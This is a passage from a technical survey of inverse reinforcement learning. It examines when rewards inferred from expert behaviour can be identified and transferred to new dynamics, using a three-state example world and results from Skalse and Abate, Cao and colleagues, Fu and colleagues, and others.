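Let u be the recovered reward minus the true one. Since both rewards fit the expert's behaviour, u lies in U_T. The recovered reward transfers to new dynamics T', meaning it produces the same policy as the true reward, exactly when u also lies in U_T'. If an observer has no reason to prefer one compatible reward to another, transfer is guaranteed only if all of U_T lies in U_T'. Since the two subspaces have the same dimension, they must then be identical.

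In the three-state world, two numbers are enough to carry out the test. Let g be the extra reward for choosing a rather than b in S, and let d be the extra reward for being in A rather than in B. The expert's choices in A and B show that the reward there is the same for both actions, and the choices in S show that

g + 0.9d = 1.8

The observer knows only this equation, which both the true reward (g = 0, d = 2) and the reward for choosing a (g = 1.8, d = 0) satisfy. With the roads swapped, b leads to A, so the advantage of a over b becomes g − 0.9d, which equals 1.8 − 1.8d by the equation. If d = 2, this is −1.8 and the agent correctly favours b. If d = 0, it is +1.8 and the agent acts like a copy of the expert. If d = −2, as in the bottom row of the table, it is 5.4 and the agent goes to B 99.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than copying the expert.

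Since d can be any number, so can the difference. For every probability strictly between 0 and 1, some compatible reward makes an agent in the swapped world pick a with that probability. Even an observer who knows the expert's behaviour perfectly therefore cannot rule out any of these probabilities for the choice in S after the swap.

Yet only one of the three free directions can lead to the wrong policy. Adding the same amount to both actions in S is harmless in both worlds, and so is adding the same amount to A and B. Some changes of dynamics also leave U_T unchanged. In the windy worlds described earlier, for example, the choice in S still depends on g + 0.9d, so all compatible rewards on states and actions give the right policy, including the perverse one. The size of a change in the dynamics is therefore a poor guide to the danger, since a strong wind that preserves the relevant comparisons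 can be safer than a small change to a single road.

### Why no guarantee covers even small changes

Skalse and Abate prove a much broader negative result for rewards that can also depend on the next state, r(s,a,s'). If the new dynamics differ from the old in even one state, some reward that fits the expert has the wrong optimal policies under the new dynamics. The proof covers every model of behaviour in which the expert's policy depends only on the average reward of each action, including perfectly optimal, Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised experts.

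A change in the outcomes of one action is enough for the argument. Suppose that the roads in the three-state world are slippery from the start, so that a leads to A with probability 0.9 and to B with probability 0.1. Adding +100 to the reward for reaching A by taking a, and −900 to the reward for reaching B by taking a, changes the average reward by 90 − 90 = 0, so the expert behaves as before and the observer can't rule out this addition. If the chance of slipping then rises from 10 to 11 per cent, the average change becomes 89 − 99 = −10, and an agent with this reward avoids a almost entirely. For any two different probability distributions over next states, there is an addition that averages to zero under the first and to any chosen number under the second.

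A reward on a transition that never happens in training, such as the one along the missing road from A to B, doesn't even need a second reward to balance it.

Every compatible reward did transfer in the windy world, because that example allowed rewards to depend only on the state and action. If rewards could also depend on the next state, an observer could add 1,000 for choosing a in A and being blown back to A. That never happened in calm weather, and the reward would fail once the wind blew.

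In 2022, Skalse and Abate wrote that if the dynamics changed only slightly, the learned reward's optimal policies would presumably be similar to the right ones. Two years later, in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they showed that this isn't guaranteed. They measure the distance between two rewards from 0 to 1, ignoring shaping, scaling and any other difference that doesn't change how policies are ranked. Two rewards are at distance 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, and at distance 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. For any change of dynamics, however slight, the set of compatible rewards has a diameter of 1 under the new dynamics. The slippery road example illustrates how this can happen, since doubling the rewards that cancel makes up for halving the change in the dynamics.

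The corresponding theorem in the same paper, for a new discount factor, requires only that the actions lead to different outcomes in at least one state, since otherwise there is nothing to plan. A shaping term built for a discount factor γ₁ but used with γ₂ splits into a correct shaping term and a remainder:

γ₁Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s')

The remainder is a bonus for entering states with high potential. If the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.89 and Φ(B) = 1,000, the agent gets an extra 10 each time it enters B. Here too, a small change can have a large effect, because nothing limits the size of Φ. By contrast, Skalse and Abate note that the learned reward transfers to any new distribution of starting states.

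The theorems also matter when the learned reward will be used only in the training environment. If an observer has a slightly wrong model of the dynamics or assumes the wrong discount factor γ, it infers the reward under different conditions from those the expert acted under. Skalse and Abate show that the learned reward may then have the wrong optimal policies even in the training environment. They find the result for the discount factor surprising, since researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily and would find it hard to tell which value an expert had used.

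### What the impossibility theorems leave open

The theorems prove that some compatible reward fails to transfer, but not that an algorithm will return that reward. They also assume a single environment, an unrestricted class of rewards, and a requirement that every reward in the class transfer. Each positive result in the literature drops at least one of these assumptions.

Skalse and Abate point out that the negative results may not hold for a restricted class of rewards, because the restriction may remove all the counterexamples. In their example, the reward is zero on all transitions but one, so the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal and getting it wrong does no harm. A more useful restriction is to rewards that depend only on the state. Another option is to observe a second expert in an environment with different dynamics.

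Limiting the size of rewards and accepting a small loss also helps. In the three-state world with rewards on states and actions, suppose the roads become slippery after the observer has left, so that each action misses its usual destination one time in ten. The advantage of a over b is then g + 0.72d, or 1.8 − 0.18d. Without a limit on rewards, d could be 100, and the agent would almost never pick a. But if all six entries must lie between −1 and 1, then d lies between −0.22 and 2, and every compatible reward leads the agent to pick a with a probability between 0.808 and 0.863. The correct probability is 0.808, so although the observer still can't tell which compatible reward is the true one, the resulting error is at most 0.055.

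Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a general theorem of this kind for a single expert. If no two rewards in the class are further apart than D, and the observer knows the expert's policy exactly, the loss in a new world is at most proportional to D² sin²θ, where θ is the largest angle between U_T and U_T'. This is because the error in the reward lies in U_T and has length at most D, so the part of it perpendicular to U_T' has length at most D sin θ, and the loss grows with the square of that length. The angle θ is 5.5 degrees for the slippery roads and 65 degrees for the swapped roads, which is so large that the bound guarantees little.

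The two results are therefore compatible, because they rest on different assumptions. Skalse and Abate allow arbitrarily large rewards and rewards for outcomes that rarely or never occur, so no change in the dynamics is small enough to guarantee transfer. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow neither, and show that the reward transfers approximately to similar dynamics. They also report that a single expert isn't enough to guarantee exact transfer to all the dynamics in any neighbourhood of the expert's own, unless the observer restricts the class of rewards. Which result is more relevant depends on how the learner represents the reward. A neural network that takes the next state as an input has nearly the freedom that Skalse and Abate assume, though its training may keep it away from the most extreme solutions.

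### Why mistakes are informative

An expert who never errs leaves far more open. Lazzati and Metelli use the name "feasible set" for all the rewards that are consistent with an expert's behaviour under a given model, and they compare these sets for several models in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025). For an expert without the entropy term, the members of the set have the form

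r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) V(s') − δ(s,a)

where δ(s,a) is zero for the expert's chosen action and can be any number from zero upwards for the others. The number δ is how much an action loses against the best one. A noisy expert reveals it, since δ is then just −log π(a|s). A perfect expert reveals only that it is not negative.

If such an expert always picks a in the three-state world, the observer can choose three values of V freely and three values of δ within their limits. The feasible set then has six dimensions, as many as the reward itself, compared with three for the noisy expert. Ng and Russell's inequalities describe the part of this set in which rewards depend only on the state. The set excludes so little that, as Cao and colleagues point out, it contains any reward that is positive for the observed action in each state and zero for the other actions. This expert also never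 visits B, so the observer would have to guess what the expert does there.

Even if the dynamics never change, an observer can learn more about the reward from a noisy expert than from a perfect one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that an observer can work out from a noisy expert's policy how the true reward ranks all policies in the training world, including bad ones. A perfect expert's policy is not generally enough to determine this ranking, except in a world with one state and two actions. If the perfect expert uses only one of several equally good actions, the observer can't even recover the full set of optimal policies.

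Some researchers try to describe all of this large set of rewards instead of picking one from it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour credit this approach to Metelli and others in 2021. They expect it to be hard to guarantee transfer for perfect experts without making further assumptions about the feasible set or narrowing the class of rewards, because the expert being nearly optimal no longer implies that the learned reward is close to the true one.

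In practice, there is no sharp line between the two kinds of expert. At a temperature of 0.1, the expert in the three-state world picks b about once in 66 million visits to S. In theory, the frequency of b still gives the exact strength of the preference, but nobody will watch long enough to measure it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's error bounds reflect this difficulty. For the usual entropy bonus, the bounds contain a factor that grows exponentially as the temperature falls. Another measure of randomness, the Tsallis entropy, avoids the exponential growth, but the observer cannot choose which kind of randomness an expert exhibits.

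### An expert with a deadline

So far the expert has had no deadline. Cao and colleagues show that with a deadline, even one expert in one environment can reveal much more about the reward.

Suppose the expert in the three-state world is in S with one choice left before the task ends, and gets no reward for where that choice leads. Under the true reward, both actions are then worth nothing, so the expert picks each half the time. With two choices left, the expert can still collect the reward in A, and picks a with probability 0.858. By contrast, an expert who gets 1.8 for choosing a picks it with probability 0.858 in both cases. The last choice depends only on immediate reward, so an observer who sees enough last choices can measure g directly and then work out d from the earlier ones. In the endless task, every choice in S reflected g and d together.

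Cao and colleagues give exact conditions under which observing one expert in one environment identifies the whole reward up to a constant, extending a result by Kim and others for deterministic worlds. The reward must not change over time, and the observer must know the reward at the end. The expert must be able to reach every state from the starting state in the same number of steps. Different sequences of actions must also produce sufficiently varied patterns of visits to the states. In a deterministic world where the expert can stay put in the starting state and reach every other state within m steps, a horizon of m + 1 steps is long enough.

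The three-state world fails the condition on timing, since an expert who starts in S is back there only at every second step. Adding an amount c to the reward in S and subtracting c/0.9 from the rewards in A and B therefore has no effect on behaviour. This ambiguity does no harm when the roads are swapped, because the agent still returns to S at every second step, but it could in a world where the agent can stay in A.

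The method needs many short episodes instead of one long record, and an expert who plans for the deadline. An expert who keeps heading for A out of habit on the last move would look to the observer like one who is rewarded for choosing a.

### What more demonstrations can and cannot settle

Real observers have a limited number of demonstrations, which adds sampling error to the ambiguity. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features and each demonstration has a fixed length, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Halving that error therefore takes twice as many demonstrations. Earlier guarantees for IRL concerned how well the learned reward explains the expert, and they improved only with 1/√n, which means that halving the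 error takes four times as many. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that for deterministic dynamics, if the expert fits the model, no method can beat the 1/n rate.

These rates apply to an error that weights each direction by how strongly it affects the expert's behaviour, so a direction with no effect gets a weight of zero. The main theorem assumes that the features allow no such directions. Where this assumption fails, the analysis still works, but only after merging all rewards that produce the same behaviour. More demonstrations from the three-state world would therefore sharpen the estimate of 1.8 in the equation g + 0.9d = 1.8, but in the endless task they would not help divide it between g and d. The results are purely theoretical, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave it to others to test how they apply to practical problems.

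The paper also shows that standard behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to the demonstrations by maximum likelihood, solves the same optimisation problem as a common form of IRL whose candidate rewards all have the form λ log π(a|s), where λ is the temperature. At temperature 1, each of these rewards is the advantage of some policy. So an IRL algorithm that considers only advantages as rewards is equivalent to behavioural cloning. An IRL algorithm can find a reward that still works under new dynamics only if its class includes other rewards and there is some reason to prefer them.

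### Predictions that need no unique reward

Economists have long studied a version of this problem called dynamic discrete choice, in which a person repeatedly picks one of several options and the researcher estimates the payoffs from the choices. In the standard version, the choices look random because the researcher can't see parts of the payoff, but their probabilities have the same form as an entropy-regularised expert's. Economists usually use the estimates to predict counterfactuals, such as what people would do under a different tax, price or rule.

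Some counterfactuals can be predicted without a unique reward. Suppose the council leaves the roads in the three-state world alone but charges a toll of 1 for choosing a. Subtracting the toll from both the true reward and a compatible reward leaves their difference unchanged, so it is still in U_T, and the dynamics are still T. All compatible rewards therefore predict that the probability of choosing a falls from 0.858 to 0.690. The same holds for any known amount added to or subtracted from the reward for any state or action.

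Compatible rewards can disagree about the effect of a proportional change. Halving the reward for A lowers the probability of a to 0.794 under the true reward, but has no effect under the reward that gives 1.8 for choosing a, because that reward assigns nothing to A. Changes to the dynamics are safe only if they pass the test with U_T and U_T'. It is therefore better to ask whether all compatible rewards agree on a particular prediction than whether the reward as a whole is identifiable.

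When they do not agree, researchers often select one reward by a convention, or normalisation. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the usual conventions into one form. The analyst chooses a policy μ and a function g(s) (unrelated to the gap g above), and requires the average reward in each state under μ to equal g(s). This adds one equation for each state, as many as there are free directions, so only one reward remains. Two examples are setting the reward of one "outside option" to zero in every state and making the rewards in each state sum to zero.

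These normalisations are interchangeable in the training world, but once the dynamics change, choosing one amounts to a claim about what the expert wants and can decide the outcome. If b is the outside option in the three-state world, with a reward of zero everywhere, then A and B must both have a reward of zero, and the only compatible reward function gives 1.8 for choosing a in S. If the rewards in each state must sum to zero, the result is +0.9 for a and −0.9 for b in S, and zero in A and B. Both reward functions are entangled, and both lead the agent to B when the roads are swapped. But an analyst who knows the true reward of one action in every state, here 0 in S, +1 in A and −1 in B, recovers the true reward function exactly.

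Hao and colleagues take the normalisation as given and study how to estimate behaviour in a known target world from demonstrations in a different source world. In their example, engineers record a driver on a closed test track to build a system for city streets. The target may differ from the source in its dynamics, discount factor or temperature. The obvious method is to estimate the reward from the source data, then treat that estimate as correct and plan in the target. However, errors in solving the source equations carry over directly into the target reward and change the target values in direct proportion to their size.

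The alternative is to solve the source and target equations together. The target equations then correct the source solution where its errors would most affect the target. To first order, errors in the source solution no longer affect the target result, but sampling noise in the source transitions and the target data remains. Hao and colleagues report that experiments in a sepsis treatment simulator agree with the theory.

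The joint method requires source data that cover the states and actions a good policy in the target world will visit. It solves a different problem from entanglement. With unlimited data, both methods converge on the same answer, and whether that answer is right depends on the normalisation. If the analyst has chosen b as the outside option, the joint method will be more efficient but will still produce the wrong policy for the swapped roads.

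### Choosing among the rewards that remain

Sometimes someone has to deploy a policy with no basis for a normalisation, no second environment and no further data. Lazzati and Metelli sort the existing ways of doing this into three groups. Best-case methods use any reward in the feasible set, in the hope that it is the right one. Worst-case methods choose the policy that minimises the largest loss over all rewards in the set. Average-case methods minimise the expected loss under some weighting of those rewards.

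The last two approaches need a limit on the size of rewards, because otherwise the possible losses are infinite. A common choice is to keep every entry between −1 and 1. The loss is the shortfall in discounted return from S, measured by the true reward and including the entropy bonuses. For an entropy-regularised agent in the three-state world with swapped roads, the three approaches give these results.

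| How the agent chooses | Probability of a, swapped roads | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.142 | 0 |
| Worst-case method | 0.538 | 2.3 |
| Average-case method, equal weights | 0.549 | 2.4 |
| Copying the expert | 0.858 | 6.8 |
| Best-case method, if unlucky | 0.900 | 7.6 |

Both cautious methods come close to tossing a coin, which is sensible for an agent that can't tell whether the expert liked A or liked choosing a. They avoid about two thirds of the loss from copying without learning anything more about the reward. The best-case method could have picked the true reward and lost nothing, or picked a reward that led to a greater loss than copying. Lazzati and Metelli cite several experimental studies in which such methods failed to generalise.

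Lazzati and Metelli also object to the other two methods. Worst-case policies can be too conservative and are generally hard to compute, and it is unclear what bias comes from limiting rewards to the range between −1 and 1. In the average-case method, weighting all rewards equally favours some kinds of expert before any behaviour is observed, because some policies are optimal more often than others when rewards are drawn at random from that range. They propose weightings that make every policy the expert might demonstrate equally likely in advance.

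Averaging also simplifies computation. A policy's expected return is linear in the reward, so the policy with the smallest average loss is the best policy for the average reward. Lazzati and Metelli call this average the centroid. They derive a formula for it under each of three models of the expert and give an algorithm that estimates it from recorded demonstrations alone. The same centroid can be used with new dynamics and new constraints, such as a budget the expert didn't have to meet.

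The centroid is a tool for making decisions, not an estimate of what the expert wants. With equal weights in the three-state world, it rewards choosing a about 1.0 more than choosing b, and being in A about 0.9 more than being in B, whereas the true differences are 0 and 2. A textbook agent without the entropy bonus doesn't hedge between the actions. On the swapped roads, the centroid favours a by 0.2, so this agent always picks a and ends up in B.

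## When a reward that depends only on the state can be recovered

The expert's behavior in the three-state world shows only that g + 0.9d = 1.8, where g is the extra reward for choosing a in S and d is the extra reward for being in A rather than B. An observer who knows that the expert's reward depends only on the state can set g to zero, which gives the correct value of d, 2. Fu and colleagues recommend this restriction when learning from a single environment, and their Theorem 5.1 gives conditions under which it produces a disentangled reward. The theorem holds in deterministic worlds, but random ones need a stronger condition, which Cao and colleagues supplied in 2021.

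### Theorem 5.1 and its proof

The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The true reward r(s) depends only on the state.
- The learned reward r'(s) also depends only on the state, and it produces the expert's policy in the training world.
- The training dynamics satisfy the decomposability condition.

Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. The dynamics are decomposable if every state is linked to every other. By the theorem, under these assumptions, r' equals r plus a constant and is therefore disentangled for all dynamics.

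The proof starts from the policy. If both rewards give the same policy, their Q-values can differ only by an amount f(s) that is the same for every action in s. Putting Q(s,a) − f(s) into the value equation gives

r'(s) = r(s) + γE[f(s')] − f(s)

which is the familiar ambiguity up to shaping, with f as the potential. But now neither r'(s) nor r(s) depends on the action, and nor does f(s). The only term left that could is E[f(s')], so it has to come out the same for every action the agent can take in s.

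In a deterministic world, each action leads to a single state, so f must have the same value in all the states that the agent can reach from s in one step. Linked states therefore have the same value of f. If all states are linked, f is a constant c, and r' equals r − (1 − γ)c everywhere.

### A state-only reward that fails

Whether a state-only reward can be recovered also depends on the dynamics, as the three-state world shows. A and B are linked because the agent can reach both from S. But S shares no predecessor with either of them, because the agent can enter S only from A or B, and those two states lead only to S. So f must be equal in A and B but can take any value in S.

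If f(S) = 10 and f(A) = f(B) = 0, the formula subtracts 10 from the reward in S and adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the rewards in A and B. The rewards in S, A and B change from 0, +1 and −1 to −10, +10 and +8. These new rewards reproduce the expert's behavior exactly, because A is still worth 2 more than B.

This kind of error shows up if B is changed so that action b keeps the agent there, while a still leads back to S. Swapping the roads doesn't expose it. Under the learned reward, staying in B earns 8 per step, while going back and forth between S and A earns −10 and +10, an average of 0. Under the true reward, staying in B earns −1 per step, while going back and forth earns an average of 0.5. The agent with the learned reward goes from S to B all but about five times in a million, and then leaves B about once in eleven million steps. Starting from S, it loses 17.6 in discounted return, including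 entropy bonuses, compared with 6.8 for an agent that copies the expert on swapped roads.

Cao and colleagues give an easier way to spot the problem. Decomposability fails exactly when there are two sets of states, S₀ and S₁, where S₁ doesn't contain every state and the agent is in S₀ at one step if and only if it is in S₁ at the next. Here S₀ could be {A, B} and S₁ could be {S}. An observer can then add any amount to the reward in S₀ and subtract it one step later, adjusted for discounting, without changing the agent's choices.

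A board game has this structure if the state records whose turn it is, because a position with White to move always leads to one with Black to move. Any task whose state includes a clock has it too. The ambiguity does no harm unless the new dynamics let a player pass or let the agent stop the clock.

The problem goes away if the same option is available during training, so that b keeps the agent in B. B can then lead to both S and B, which links them, and all three states are connected. The expert now picks a in S with probability 0.904 and stays in B with probability 0.184. The observer can work out from the choice in S that V(A) − V(B) = 2.49, and from the choice in B that V(S) − V(B) = 1.65. Setting V(B) to zero and substituting these values into r(s) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')] gives −0.69 in S, 0.31 in A and −1.69 in B, which is the true reward minus 0.69 in every state.

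Fu and colleagues suggest satisfying the condition by adding a self-transition at every state of a world in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Each state is then linked to all its successors, and because every state can be reached from every other, these links connect all the states. They also write that all the environments in their experiments satisfy the condition. Ni and colleagues, who use the theorem unchanged for their own method, call the condition mild. That is reasonable for a deterministic world, since a single option to wait was enough here.

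### What goes wrong when outcomes are random

Suppose that every action in every state leads to all the states with equal probability. The agent's actions then have no effect on where it goes, so the expert picks every action equally often whatever the state-only reward is, and an observer learns nothing about that reward. Yet Theorem 5.1 should apply, because any state can reach any pair of states in one step and so all states are linked.

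The proof fails where it moves from averages to individual values. If the reward depends only on the state, then E[f(s')] is the same for every action in a state s. Fu and colleagues conclude that f itself is the same in every successor of s, which follows if each action has one outcome but not if it has several. In the uniform world, for example, the average of f is the same for every action, whatever f is.

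Recovery can also fail in less extreme worlds. Suppose every action in the three-state world has a one-in-ten chance of failing and leaving the agent where it is. Every state now has a self-transition, which seems to be what Fu and colleagues prescribed, and all states are linked through S. But the agent can't choose to stay. Both actions in S are equally likely to leave it there, so comparing them still shows only that f(A) = f(B). Rewards of −9.1, +9.1 and +7.1 reproduce the expert's behaviour perfectly in this world, but fail in the same way as before if b later keeps the agent in B.

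The correct condition compares actions. For any two actions a and b in the same state, equal averages mean that

Σ_s' [T(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,b)] f(s') = 0

The observer can recover a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if every f that satisfies this equation for all s, a and b is constant. If so, f is constant and the rest of the original proof holds. If a non-constant f satisfies the equation, adding γE[f(s')] − f(s) to the true reward gives another state-only reward with the same policy. The added term is not constant, because it is at most −(1 − γ) max f where f is highest and at least −(1 − γ) min f, which is larger, where f is lowest.

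This is Corollary 3 of Cao and colleagues in different notation. They choose one reference action, subtract its transition matrix from those of the other actions, and require that constant vectors are the only ones that all the resulting matrices map to zero. They remark that Fu and colleagues do not state precisely what role the choice of actions plays in their condition, and that the condition is insufficient on some readings. In their counterexample, which is simpler than the uniform world, the agent has only one action, so there are no choices to observe even though all states may be linked.

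The condition can be checked with linear algebra alone. Each comparison between two actions in a state gives a row with one number for each possible next state, which is the difference between the two actions' probabilities of leading there. With n states, the rows must have rank n − 1. In the original three-state world, the choice in S gives the row (0, 1, −1) for S, A and B, while A and B give only zeros, so the rank is 1 instead of the required 2. The option to stay in B adds the row (1, 0, −1), which raises the rank to 2.

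Randomness alone does not prevent an observer from recovering the reward. On the slippery roads, where a leads to A nine times in ten and b leads to B nine times in ten, the comparison in S gives 0.8[f(A) − f(B)] = 0, so f(A) = f(B), as in the deterministic version. Cao and colleagues prove that decomposability is still enough if each state has at least as many actions with independent outcome probabilities as possible next states. An observer can then add and subtract the comparisons to isolate each outcome. Decomposability is also necessary in every world, random or not. The mistake in Theorem 5.1 is therefore that its conditions on the dynamics are too weak.

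*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the same condition determines when a reward can be recovered, up to a constant, from two experts who share that reward and an environment but discount the future differently.

Even when a world satisfies the condition, recovering the reward can take an impractical amount of data. Suppose b keeps the agent in B only one time in a hundred and otherwise lets it return to S. The rank is 2, so unlimited data would determine the reward. But the expert's log-odds between the two actions in B are now only 0.009 times V(S) − V(B). After 40,000 visits to B, sampling noise in those log-odds is about 0.01, which leaves an error of about 1.1 in V(S) − V(B), as large as the rewards themselves. Cao and colleagues note more generally that the stability of such estimates depends on how close the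 system of equations is to losing rank.

### What a deadline adds

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies deterministic worlds in which the expert has a deadline and rewards can depend on actions. They call a world weakly identifiable if the expert's behaviour determines the total reward of every trajectory, up to a constant for each starting state. They call it strongly identifiable if the behaviour determines the reward of every state and action, up to a single constant.

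Deterministic worlds with one starting state are always weakly identifiable when the expert is entropy-regularised. In such a world, the expert can carry out any trajectory, and it chooses each with probability proportional to the exponential of the trajectory's total reward, so the observer can infer the totals from the frequencies. Recovering the individual rewards then requires solving a system of linear equations, one for each trajectory. When γ = 1, the coefficient of each reward is the number of times the trajectory collects it. Strong identifiability requires enough variety among trajectories of the same length.

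An example from Cao and colleagues shows the difference from Theorem 5.1. From state X the agent can go to Y or Z, from Y it must go to X, and from Z it must go to Y. Y and Z are linked through X, but X shares no predecessor with either, so the observer can't recover even a state-only reward in an endless task. If the final reward is known and the horizon is seven steps, however, the observer can recover any reward that stays the same over time, including one that depends on actions. The agent can return from X to X in two steps or three, so trajectories of equal length visit the states in different proportions.

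The three-state world fails both conditions. In deterministic worlds where the agent can reach any state from any other, decomposability is the stricter of the two. An observer who watches an expert work to a known deadline therefore needs a weaker condition on the dynamics and doesn't have to assume that the expert is indifferent between actions.

Kim and colleagues use the uniform world to refute what they call a common misconception in the field, that even in random worlds the probability of an expert's trajectory is proportional to the probability of its transitions times the exponential of its reward. In their example, one state has a reward 10 higher than all the others. The formula predicts that trajectories through that state will be far more common, but no policy can make them more common, because the agent has no influence over where it goes. Fu and colleagues use this formula to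 set up the learning problem.

### A proposed replacement based on rank

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also find fault with decomposability, but for the opposite reason. They consider it overly restrictive and hard to verify, and they propose a condition on a single matrix instead. Let P contain the probability of moving from each state to each other state when the expert follows its policy. Zhang and colleagues claim that a learned reward is disentangled for all dynamics if

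rank(P − I) = n − 1

when the discount factor approaches 1, and they describe this condition as both necessary and sufficient.

Their proof begins with the same equation as the original, r'(s) − r(s) = γE[f(s')] − f(s), which holds for every action, but then averages it over the expert's actions. This leaves one equation for each state, (γP − I)f = r' − r. Averaging removes the comparison between actions, which was the only thing that restricted f, so any function f satisfies the averaged equation for some r'.

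The next step is also flawed. Zhang and colleagues replace the right-hand side with zero, let γ approach 1, and observe that only constant functions solve (P − I)f = 0. But a right-hand side of zero means that the learned reward already equals the true one, which is what they set out to prove. Also, for any γ below 1, the matrix γP − I has full rank n, so the version of the condition that includes the discount factor never holds.

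The rank of P − I measures whether the expert always ends up in the same part of the world. It equals n − 1 when there is exactly one set of states that the expert eventually enters and never leaves. The rank does not measure how much the expert's choices reveal about the reward.

The table compares the three conditions in five worlds with three states each. In the last world, an agent in a corridor can wait or go through one of two doors. Each door leads to a room that the agent never leaves. The observer watches many episodes.

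| World | All states linked | Rank of action comparisons (2 needed) | Rank of P − I (2 required by Zhang and colleagues) | State-only reward recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-state world | No | 1 | 2 | No |
| With an option to stay in B | Yes | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Every action fails one time in ten | Yes | 1 | 2 | No |
| Every action leads anywhere with equal probability | Yes | 0 | 2 | No |
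| Corridor with two rooms | Yes | 2 | 1 | Yes |

The rank of P − I gives the wrong answer in four of the five worlds, so the condition is neither sufficient nor necessary.

Zhang and colleagues argue that their condition almost always holds in large environments. Since the true P is usually unknown, they draw each of its rows at random, with all probability distributions over the next state equally likely (a flat Dirichlet prior). They examine the singular values of P − I, which measure how much the matrix stretches or shrinks vectors in different directions. A singular value of zero means that the matrix erases one direction, and a value close to zero means that noise could easily hide what remains of it. They prove that one singular value is zero and that the others approach 1 as the number of states n grows, differing from 1 by at most order n^(−1/4). Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states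 match this result, which still holds if a limited number of obstacles rule out some transitions.

This result is about P − I and doesn't carry over to the comparison between actions. In a large random world of this kind, every entry of P is tiny, so the singular values of P − I lie near 1 mainly because of the identity matrix I. The correct condition doesn't contain I. If two actions have transition probabilities drawn independently from the same prior, the matrix comparing them has rank n − 1 with probability 1, so the observer can recover a state-only reward in principle. But the matrix's largest singular value is only about 2√2/√n, or 0.09 for 900 states and 0.06 for 2,500.

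Each action can lead to so many states that their values average out. If the values of the 900 states have a standard deviation of 1, the two actions typically differ in Q by about 0.04, and the expert chooses the better one only about 51% of the time. Recovering the reward therefore gets harder as the number of states in such a world grows, whereas Zhang and colleagues conclude that recovery remains robust. The prior is also an unrealistic model of a maze, where an agent can only move to neighbouring positions.

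Others have reported disappointing transfer with AIRL, the algorithm of Fu and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues use the rank condition to attribute this to the choice of reinforcement learning method during training. The theorem can't support that explanation, though their experiments may.

### When actions have costs

All of these conditions assume that the true reward depends only on the state. This is often false, because effort, fuel use and wear also depend on the agent's actions. Whether the observer will notice that the assumption is false depends on the environment.

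Cao and colleagues give an exact test. A state-only reward fits the expert's policy if and only if there is a function v such that, for every state and every pair of actions,

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = γ Σ_s' [T(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,b)] v(s')

at temperature 1. In the earlier example of 100 states and ten actions, where the policy determines 900 numbers, a state-only reward has only 99 degrees of freedom apart from the constant if the rank condition holds. That leaves 801 ways in which the data could contradict it. In a small world there may be hardly any.

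Suppose that, in the three-state world where b lets the agent rest in B, leaving B with action a carries a penalty of 2. The expert still leaves B on 77 per cent of its visits. State-only rewards of −2.22 in S, +3 in A and −1 in B reproduce its behaviour exactly. This world is decomposable and satisfies the correct condition, so these are the only state-only rewards that fit, up to a constant. They are still wrong because, as with the earlier penalty on b, they represent a penalty on an action as a difference between states, here a lower reward in S and a higher one in A.

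If the ground is tilted, an agent in B slides down to S unless it makes an effort to stay. An agent with the true reward makes that effort on about 3 per cent of its visits to B, because staying is both tiring and unpleasant. An agent with the learned reward makes it on 23 per cent, because that reward has no penalty for effort and too large a penalty for S.

In other worlds, the data contradict the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. Suppose taking b lowers the reward by 0.5 in every state of the original three-state world. In A, the expert then picks a 62 per cent of the time even though both actions lead to S, which no state-only reward can explain. For such cases, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing v by least squares, which makes the reward depend on the action as little as possible.

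That method recovers the cost of 0.5 in A and B but not in S. The expert's preference in S is worth 2.3, of which 1.8 comes from reaching A and 0.5 from avoiding b, but least squares attributes all of it to reaching A. A better model would be the reward r(s) + c(a), in which each action has the same cost in every state. The choices in A then show that b costs 0.5 more than a, and subtracting this from 2.3 leaves the correct 1.8. This works because two actions in A have the same outcome, so only a difference in cost can explain a preference between them.

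Most learning algorithms don't run such a test. If the researcher specifies a state-only reward, the algorithm returns the one that fits best by its own criterion, and poor performance may be the only sign of a misfit, if there is any sign at all. Fu and colleagues compared both forms of their algorithm on four simulated control tasks without changing the dynamics, and the state-only form scored lower on every one. The gap was largest on the running task Half-Cheetah, where the state-only form scored 892, the form that could use actions scored 1,840, and the expert scored 1,811. The standard reward for this task penalizes torque, which could explain part of the gap, but the comparison doesn't separate this from other causes, such as the state-only form being harder to train.

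Another response is to add the missing information to the state. If the state includes the agent's last action, a penalty of 0.5 for choosing b becomes a penalty of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for having just chosen it, and the reward is formally state-only again. But this brings back the ambiguity between g and d. In the original three-state world, the expert only arrives in A by a. After someone swaps the roads, the agent arrives in A by b. That state never occurred in training, so the learned reward for it is a guess.

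## Learning from experts in several environments

A state-only reward can't represent a penalty for an action, and in a small environment the data may not reveal this error. An observer who sees experts act on the same reward under different dynamics doesn't need to assume that the reward is state-only. The observer finds all the rewards that fit the behaviour in each environment, including those that depend on actions, and keeps only the ones that fit in every environment.

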